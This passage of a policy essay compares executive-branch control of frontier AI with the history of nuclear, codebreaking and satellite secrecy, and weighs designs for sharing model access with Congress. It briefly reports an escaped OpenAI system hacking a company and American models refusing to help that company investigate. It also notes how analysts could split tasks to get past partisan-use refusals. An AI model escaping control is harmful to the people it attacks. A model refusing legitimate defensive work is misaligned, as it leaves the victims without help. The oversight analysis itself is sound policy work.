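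The Joint Committee had the staff and authority to act on what it learned. It averaged about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow the commission's own experts and facilities. From 1951, the commission had to submit any plan to share restricted data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave members time to block it. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions. The June 2026 order also has a 30-day period, during which the executive has access to a company's model, but it gives Congress nothing. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of congressional veto in 1983, so Congress could not simply copy the old arrangement.

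The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was much better at getting information than at sharing it. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were, and found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. In November 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission was still commenting on a bill that would require the Joint Committee's members to report formally to their own chambers each year.

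Like the commission, the committee also wanted more nuclear power and more weapons. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme, had inside the committee. By the 1970s many members of Congress were worried about reactor safety, and the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in 1977. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter now requires officials to keep the ordinary committees informed instead.

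A president could not use an atomic bomb against a rival candidate, but the secrecy around the bomb was useful in domestic politics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The case began with a letter from the former staff director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

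The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. Within the United States, companies could own reactors after 1954, but nobody outside the executive branch has ever controlled a nuclear weapon.

### Codebreaking and SHAMROCK

Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a secret order. For the next two decades it had the country's largest group of codebreakers, and few people outside government published serious work on ciphers.

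In August 1945 Army officers asked three telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep handing over international telegrams as they had during the war. The government had no warrants. The NSA later inherited the programme, which was called SHAMROCK. In the early 1960s companies began to store telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA's computers search them for particular names. By the 1970s NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month.

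From 1967 to 1973 the agency also kept a watch list of more than 1,600 Americans, later called MINARET. The list included civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and two senators, Frank Church and Howard Baker, according to an NSA history that the government declassified more fully in 2013. Church later led the investigation that exposed SHAMROCK.

Company executives knew about SHAMROCK for 30 years, but most of Congress and the courts did not. The defence secretary ended it in May 1975, as Congress was starting to investigate. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring warrants from a special court for much of this surveillance.

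### The rediscovery of public-key encryption

The NSA lost its near-monopoly on the mathematics of encryption in a different way. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. Public-key encryption removes that step, because anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, and only the recipient can unlock it. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked this out between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ told the NSA, and both agencies kept it secret.

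Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT produced a practical version the next year. None of them knew about the earlier secret work at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which acknowledged it only in 1997. The American government tried secrecy orders, voluntary review of papers and export controls, but by 2000 it had largely given up restricting commercial encryption.

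Anthropic and OpenAI also found the encryption weaknesses of 2026 independently. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). If two companies can find a mathematical secret independently, a third probably can too.

Some secrets of this kind have lasted for years, though. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and outside researchers did not publish it until 1990. AI is likely to shorten such intervals, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model on the same problem.

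The NSA lost control of encryption, but it kept its lead in intercepting messages and breaking codes. VandeHei writes that much of the world's most advanced codebreaking still takes place at the agency's headquarters.

### Reconnaissance satellites

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began work in 1961. The government did not admit it existed until September 1992. Some members of Congress's defence and spending committees knew about it, as did the intelligence committees created in the 1970s. So did many employees of Lockheed, Kodak and the other companies that built the satellites.

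The executive gained little from satellites in domestic politics, and secrecy about aerial spying may have hurt the party in power. In the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower had photographs from spy planes that gave him good reason to doubt this, but he would not publish them. Kennedy narrowly beat Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was well ahead.

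The office itself escaped a lot of scrutiny. In 1994 leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that nobody had properly told them about its new headquarters, a complex near Washington that cost about $300 million. They had clearances and a legal right to the facts, but they had missed the project even though its large buildings were visible from the road. The next year it emerged that the office had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent money.

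Competition ended the American government's monopoly on satellite images. The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites from 1962, and a 1992 law made it easier for American companies to sell images from space. From 1999 anyone could buy pictures that showed objects about a metre across. Reporters now use commercial images to check what governments say about bombed buildings and prison camps.

### Six tests

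The table applies six questions to each technology. The answers for AI describe late 2026.

| Test | Nuclear weapons | Codebreaking | Spy satellites | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it useful for domestic politics? | Not as a weapon | Yes, for spying on opponents | Slightly | Yes, for most office work as well as spying |
| Does it replace skilled staff? | No | Some, such as people who sort messages | Some, such as spy-plane pilots | Some, in many professions |
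| Could overseers use it to oversee? | No | Hardly | Slightly, to check claims about foreign forces | Yes |
| Did private firms create it? | Under government contract | Partly | Under government contract | Yes, to sell to anyone |
| Can it be copied cheaply? | No | The mathematics can, the listening network can't | No | A finished model can, but running it takes costly chips |
| Does holding it speed up the next version? | Slightly | Slightly | Hardly | Yes, if the holder can train models |

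AI differs most clearly from the atomic bomb in staffing. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes a group of AI agents that developed two attacks on ciphers for roughly $100,000 each. The human researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results. Neither attack threatened systems in use, but the NSA once needed mathematicians with rare skills for this kind of work.

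Private ownership makes AI less worrying than earlier classified technologies. Lockheed built satellites for the government and could not sell them to a political party. Anthropic and OpenAI develop models with investors' money and want as many customers as possible, so an executive that wants a monopoly on the models has to take them from the companies.

Cheap copying also makes a monopoly harder to keep. In April 2026 Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that within about six months downloadable models might match the best ones at finding bugs. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, even with spies. Katzke and Futerman point out that anyone who stole a model could close the gap at very little cost. But a copy stolen by China would not help Congress, which benefits only when somebody publishes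 or sells a comparable model.

The last test could matter most. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the view that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead keeps growing. Nuclear weapons development did not work quite like this. An atomic bomb sets off a hydrogen bomb, but people still had to design the hydrogen bomb.

However, this advantage goes to whoever trains the next model, and the NSA does not train frontier models. An agency that borrows a model for testing cannot use it to build a successor faster unless it also has the researchers and a large number of chips. For now the companies benefit, but that would change if the government ran the leading project itself.

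### The case for a difference in kind

The first argument is that AI is general-purpose. A satellite takes pictures and can't help the president with legal work, but the same frontier model can look for flaws in a foreign network and draft a reply to a congressional subpoena.

The second argument is that overseers need AI to do their own jobs. Symington lacked facts, and once he joined the right committee he could read a list of warheads and understand it. No one thought he needed to use the weapons himself to oversee them. Giving overseers information was nearly enough for the earlier technologies, but a committee overseeing AI could have every log and still lack the tools to search them well.

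Katzke and Futerman go further about superintelligence. They argue that liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of limiting rulers, and that superintelligence might be a source of power too great for any limit to be credible. If so, they suggest, the best remaining hope might be an enlightened despot. Their argument concerns a technology far beyond Mythos and assumes that one group gets superintelligence well before anyone else.

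Generality alone does not set AI apart from earlier technologies, because computers were also general, and for decades the security agencies had some of the best. IBM delivered a machine called Harvest to the NSA in 1962 that was far better at searching text than anything on sale, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory received the first Cray-1 supercomputer in 1976. Congress could have used such machines too, yet no president turned the agencies' lead into a hold on power. However, a computer in 1976 needed a programmer for every new task, so a president with the fastest one still depended on skilled people, and frontier models are starting to remove that limit.

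### The case for continuity

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the decisive change came in 1945, when the atomic bomb transformed the presidency even though no president could use it against Congress. The Manhattan Project showed that the executive could spend vast sums in secret and answer to almost nobody. After the war, presidents kept sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Since they might have to do so within minutes, Americans came to treat them as commanders who were always on duty and dangerous to question. Wills traces the growth of official secrecy, covert operations and undeclared wars to this change.

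If Wills is right, the first test in the table is too narrow, because a technology can shift power at home without being useful in domestic politics. The executive's early access to AI might do the same if members of Congress get used to the idea that only the NSA understands the most dangerous models and stop asking about them. Something similar happened to physicists. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that secrecy seemed less strange to them in peacetime because so many had lived with it during the war.

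Wills probably overstates how much the bomb expanded presidential power. Roosevelt had greatly enlarged the presidency before the bomb existed, and the Cold War would have brought a large standing army and more spies without it. Congress also took back some of its power in the 1970s, when presidents had thousands of nuclear weapons.

Other writers saw a constitutional problem in the bomb itself. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had handed nuclear decisions to a small group of experts, which he called guardianship, and that technical knowledge did not qualify those experts to make moral choices for everyone else. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature, argued that nuclear weapons bypass two checks on war, because Congress has no time to debate and the president no longer needs large numbers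 of soldiers to agree to fight. People now worry that automated armies would also remove the need for soldiers' agreement, so AI would extend a change that the bomb began.

SHAMROCK is more direct evidence that AI continues an older pattern, because the executive was already using a secret technology on its own citizens. It also weakens the hope that people will expose abuses, since the programme stayed secret for 30 years, through six presidencies, even though many officials and employees of three companies had to cooperate. AI that needs fewer people would remove a check that had already often failed.

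*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that AI may come to resemble the early nuclear programme more closely because people deliberately imitate the Manhattan Project. Officials who think of AI as a bomb are likely to favour secrecy and government ownership, even though AI is much easier to copy than a bomb and has millions of harmless uses.

### Which differences survive

AI differs from earlier classified technologies mostly in degree. The executive could already spy on its opponents with telegrams and computers, and machines had already replaced some skilled workers. AI does both across a much wider range of work, though slow adoption reduces the effect. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is privately owned and easy to copy, but these differences make a lasting monopoly less likely.

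The sixth difference is currently one of degree, because people still direct AI research. It would become a difference in kind if AI could do that research alone and the government controlled the leading project. The government's lead would then keep growing by itself, which never happened with the bomb, the NSA or the satellites.

AI does differ from earlier classified technologies in its generality and its usefulness for oversight. The second difference matters more, because the computer was general too, but no earlier secret technology could do so much of an overseer's own work. How much it matters depends on how far the agency's models are ahead of those available to its overseers. If a committee can buy a model nearly as good as the NSA's, the powers that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had in the 1950s would be enough, provided it uses them more sceptically. If the NSA had a far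 better model for several years, a committee with all those powers could receive every document it asked for and still miss important information in them.

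## Ways to share access across institutions

Other institutions could get better models, or learn more about how the executive uses its own, without taking anything away from the NSA. The table compares six designs as they stood in December 2026.

| Design | Gap it narrows | Leak risk and delay | Who could end it | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching access for Congress | Capability | A few more users; days to install | Congress, or a developer under pressure | None |
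| Civilian-led testing | Mostly information | Less experienced guards; a slower start | The president, unless a law requires it | Partial: Commerce tests models, but the NSA designates them |
| Published thresholds and powers | Information | Almost no leaks; slow to amend | Legislators | European Union |
| Usage logs | Information | Logs reveal targets; little delay | The president | Reportedly, for the 30-day tests |
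| Rules against partisan use | Neither, but they limit the harm | No leaks; some proper work refused | Agencies and developers | Partial |
| Several suppliers and time limits | Capability | More copies to guard; some models released too early | The president for suppliers, Congress for limits | Several suppliers, but no time limit |

### Matching access

Under a matching-access rule, cleared congressional staff and auditors could use any model that the executive uses, within a fixed number of days, on computers the executive does not run. No bill contains this exact rule, but Davidson and colleagues propose something close to it. They would share dangerous capabilities with auditors, safety institutes and both the executive and legislative branches, and have several of those bodies monitor the use.

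They would share the more dangerous abilities less widely. People who secure critical systems would get access to hacking ability first, and only a few government bodies would oversee weapons research. They think skill at strategy should usually be public or, if that would cause too much disruption, available to representatives of every political party. Congress would mostly want a model for analysis and planning, so much of the benefit of matching the executive's access comes from abilities that are fairly safe to share.

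O'Keefe's proposed Congressional AI Research Office could run such a scheme. It would have staff with security clearances, secure computers and a place where members of Congress could try out prototypes. Each party would have its own team, and there would also be some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. O'Keefe designed the office to assess systems that agencies want permission to deploy, and he argues that Congress should not depend on executive bodies such as CAISI for this.

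Congress would have to test new models much faster than usual. Its research service tested six models over two years, according to FedScoop, and a developer can release several new ones in that time. At the average rate of progress, if staff got each model a week after the NSA, they would be using models about 0.3 points behind the NSA's on Epoch's index, compared with 28 points after a two-year wait.

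Congress could also end the arrangement itself, just as a new majority stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The executive might press a developer to cut off a committee, but a contract could prevent that. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. Congress could demand the same protection for its own copy.

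### From designation to a first query

Suppose Congress has passed a seven-day matching rule and set up O'Keefe's office. A developer then submits a new model under the June order.

1. **Day 0:** The NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model. The law requires both the NSA and the developer to notify the intelligence committees and the office, so the agency can't delay the process by staying silent.
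2. **Day 1:** The developer gives the NSA access, which starts the order's window of up to 30 days. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and sends it to the office.
3. **Day 4:** The developer installs a copy on the office's isolated servers, and technicians check that the fingerprints match. If the NSA received a version with fewer safeguards, the office gets that version too.
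4. **Day 6:** Staff from both parties test the copy on invented data. The Senate Intelligence Committee obtains the NSA's usage log so far, using its existing right to request material.
5. **Day 7:** A committee aide enters the first query, asking the model to find every logged request that came from outside the testing team or named an American.

If the model reduced 40,000 entries to 60, the aides could read all 60 themselves. They could also run the search again with another company's model in case the first missed something. They would have more than three weeks to question the agency before the window closed.

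The example has some weak points. Models are designated for their hacking ability, so an agency could buy another kind of model under an ordinary contract and never trigger the rule. It would be safer for the time limit to start when an agency first uses a model, however the agency obtained it. The NSA might also train its copy further on intercepted messages. That version would contain real secrets, so the committee might have to test it at the NSA, where the agency could watch the tests. The office would also need scarce chips, though far fewer than an agency with thousands of users.

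### Logs that an agency cannot quietly edit

A committee with its own copy of a model would still need the agency's usage log. An agency can edit an ordinary log, but a simple technique makes edits detectable. The system gives each entry a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Each evening the agency sends the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the requests, to its inspector general and the intelligence committees. If the committees later obtain the log, they can recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the ones they received.

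This technique can't detect requests that nobody logged, such as those an analyst makes on a duplicate copy. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing access to models without safeguards only through an interface that records every use, or only with several people's permission. They also note that some misuse is visible only over many sessions, so reviewers need a long history of use and some knowledge of each user's duties.

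A complete log would be extremely sensitive because it would name the NSA's targets. The public could still learn something from a register like the one *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes, which would list every programme that deploys frontier AI. Officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. The Director of National Intelligence already publishes yearly estimates of how many people the agencies target under some surveillance laws, so the agencies can evidently work with some figures made public.

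The unpublished August rules reportedly require logs of the 30-day tests, but the administration could drop that requirement without telling anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model and its telemetry, the automatic records of how it ran. Because that duty applies to companies, Congress would need another provision to cover an agency's own use.

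### Civilian-led testing

If a civilian office such as CAISI led testing, the models and test records would be held outside the intelligence agencies. CAISI doesn't hack foreign governments, so its staff have less reason to keep a model after a test. NSA analysts could still contribute, since CAISI's agreements already let evaluators from other agencies take part.

Two days after the June order, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop. That is more than six times its budget at the time. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

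The bill would also move some evaluation outside government. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" that could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would choose and presumably pay their own verifiers, which is a conflict of interest. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on the verifiers' independence.

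Testing under civilian leadership would still be subject to the president, who could silence CAISI again, as the White House did in May. A law could set CAISI's duties and guarantee that Congress gets its test results. Civilian leadership also has a security drawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The warning applies to the NSA too, but the NSA has more experience guarding secrets than CAISI.

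### Thresholds and powers in public law

The European Union has the clearest working example of access powers set out in published law. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the office is investigating serious risks across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts, and a request for access must state its legal basis and reasons. Developers can therefore check whether a demand is lawful, which they can't easily do when the threshold for access is classified.

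Hurel's RUSI article reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining "appropriate". The Commission is also an executive body, so its access does not help the European Parliament. But the Commission has no army or spy service that could use the models. The AI Act exempts AI used only for national security, so its rules would not show how a member state's spy agencies use a model.

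In the United States, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to ask for its standards, the roles of each agency and a way for companies to appeal (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They also asked whether outside experts could help with the benchmarks and how officials record the changes they informally ask developers to make. The senators wanted Congress and the administration to write a public law. They argued that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that a company hacked by an escaped OpenAI system in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

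A law can make the rule, the powers and the appeals process public while keeping the test questions secret. Officials could reasonably object that publishing the questions too would make the test easy to game.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a public threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so the law might miss capable models trained more efficiently. The bill's definition of deployment could be more useful. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, which includes supplying it for use but not lending it mainly for evaluation. A developer might therefore have to disclose a model once an agency moved from testing it to using it, although the developer could redact details for national security.

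### Rules against partisan use

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against government AI serving partisan interests. They would write these rules into contracts between developers and agencies, and into "model specs", documents describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Contracts allow penalties after misuse, and a well-trained model can refuse when someone attempts it.

Some limits on misuse already exist. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. NSPM-11 forbids security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It doesn't mention election campaigns, and it leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads. The next president could replace it as easily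 as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

A good rule is hard to write because official and partisan work overlap. A speech defending the president's budget could be either. The House's experience with Copilot, which declined to criticise politicians, shows how a broad rule can hinder legitimate work. A narrower rule would suit the NSA better. Its analysts have no official reason to write campaign messages or score American voters, so the agency's version of the model could refuse both and alert the inspector general. An analyst could still disguise the task or split it into innocent-looking pieces, though reviewers might notice this in the logs.

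Under a clause in NSPM-11, a developer that discovered partisan use could not switch the model off, which makes contracts harder to enforce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the clause settles, on the government's terms, who controls a deployed system. The clause has a sound purpose, since soldiers need their software to keep working during a contract dispute. Congress could keep it and require developers to report suspected partisan use to the intelligence committees.

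### Several suppliers and a time limit

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to buy from several companies. It says agencies need to catch up with the models available to the public, a fair concern given their shortage of chips. Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers for a different reason, to keep one company's hidden loyalties or flaws from spreading through the whole government. They warn that using several contractors would not provide this protection if all of them build on the same company's model.

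Having several AI suppliers protects the government from any one company, but it protects the public from the government less well, because an agency can replace a supplier that refuses a request with one that agrees. Congress benefits mainly by being able to use one company's model to check another's.

Limiting the government's power to withhold models would help the public more directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and a final order could be renewed only with a new finding. If a final order followed a provisional one, the public could wait 135 days for a model before the first renewal. At the average rate of progress, models improve by about 5 points in that time. Congress would receive every order, and no federal official could restrict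 a model for that kind of risk in any other way.

The Center for American Progress proposes a disclosure rule and a congressional override, which would go further because they would also cover export controls. Disclosure might expose private requests like the one OpenAI received in June, if the law counted them as restrictions. An override would be hard to use, because Congress would have to pass a law that the president could veto. Automatic expiry works better because a restriction ends unless officials justify it again.

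A time limit on withholding a dangerous model could force it onto the market before hospitals had repaired their software, so some power to extend the limit is necessary. But an agency that uses the model for spying has a reason to keep asking for extensions. Congress could remove that incentive by letting agencies use withheld models only for testing and repairs.

Obernolte's bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

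### More users and more leaks

Each additional user adds some risk of a leak, but a small group adds little when the agency already has hundreds of users. To use invented numbers, suppose 500 NSA staff can use a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something from it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Adding 20 congressional staff with the same chance of leaking raises it to about 41%.

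The security risk also depends on the type of access. Someone who can only send requests to a model might leak an answer, such as working attack code, but can't copy the model itself. Each extra installed copy is another one that could be stolen, so Congress should have one well-guarded copy rather than one for each committee.

Neither Congress nor the executive branch has a clean security record. In 2018 a former security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. The year before, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The June order, as published by the White House, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. If a rural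 hospital can safely be given a model, it is hard to argue that the model is too secret for the cleared staff of an intelligence committee.

### Legislators who misuse AI or ignore it

A committee chair could use a powerful model to find damaging information about a rival or plan a campaign. If Congress gets matching access, it should come with the same logging and ban on partisan use that apply to agencies. Both parties' staff need equal access, even if the majority has a larger budget. Nonpartisan staff should keep the logs, because the majority could otherwise read the minority's questions and learn what the minority was investigating. Misuse by Congress would be less dangerous than misuse by the executive, since legislators can't order arrests or command troops.

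Congress might also do nothing with its access. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make oversight take much less work by letting staff question a complicated record in ordinary language, but that it cannot make unwilling legislators do it. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and that his new office would be unlikely to change that. Giving the minority its own staff and access would at least let it ask questions when the majority didn't want to.

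### The president's claim to control secrets

Presidents of both parties have claimed constitutional authority to decide who sees national security secrets. In 1998 the Clinton administration's Justice Department argued that Congress could not let intelligence employees take classified information to its committees without their superiors' approval. The Supreme Court's language in *Egan* about the president's control of such information supports this claim.

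But *Egan* left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and Congress has often done so. It wrote the secrecy rules for atomic energy in 1946, and it later required presidents to inform the intelligence committees. In 1998 it passed a whistleblower law over the Justice Department's objection, though that law requires employees to go through an inspector general before going to Congress. The courts have never settled how far Congress can go.

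Congress could avoid the dispute for many models by getting them from their developers under its own contracts, including versions with fewer safeguards if the developers agreed. The current executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a model that a company built with its own money does not become classified just because the NSA has tested it. The president would have a much stronger claim to control access to the NSA's logs and to any version the agency had trained on classified data.
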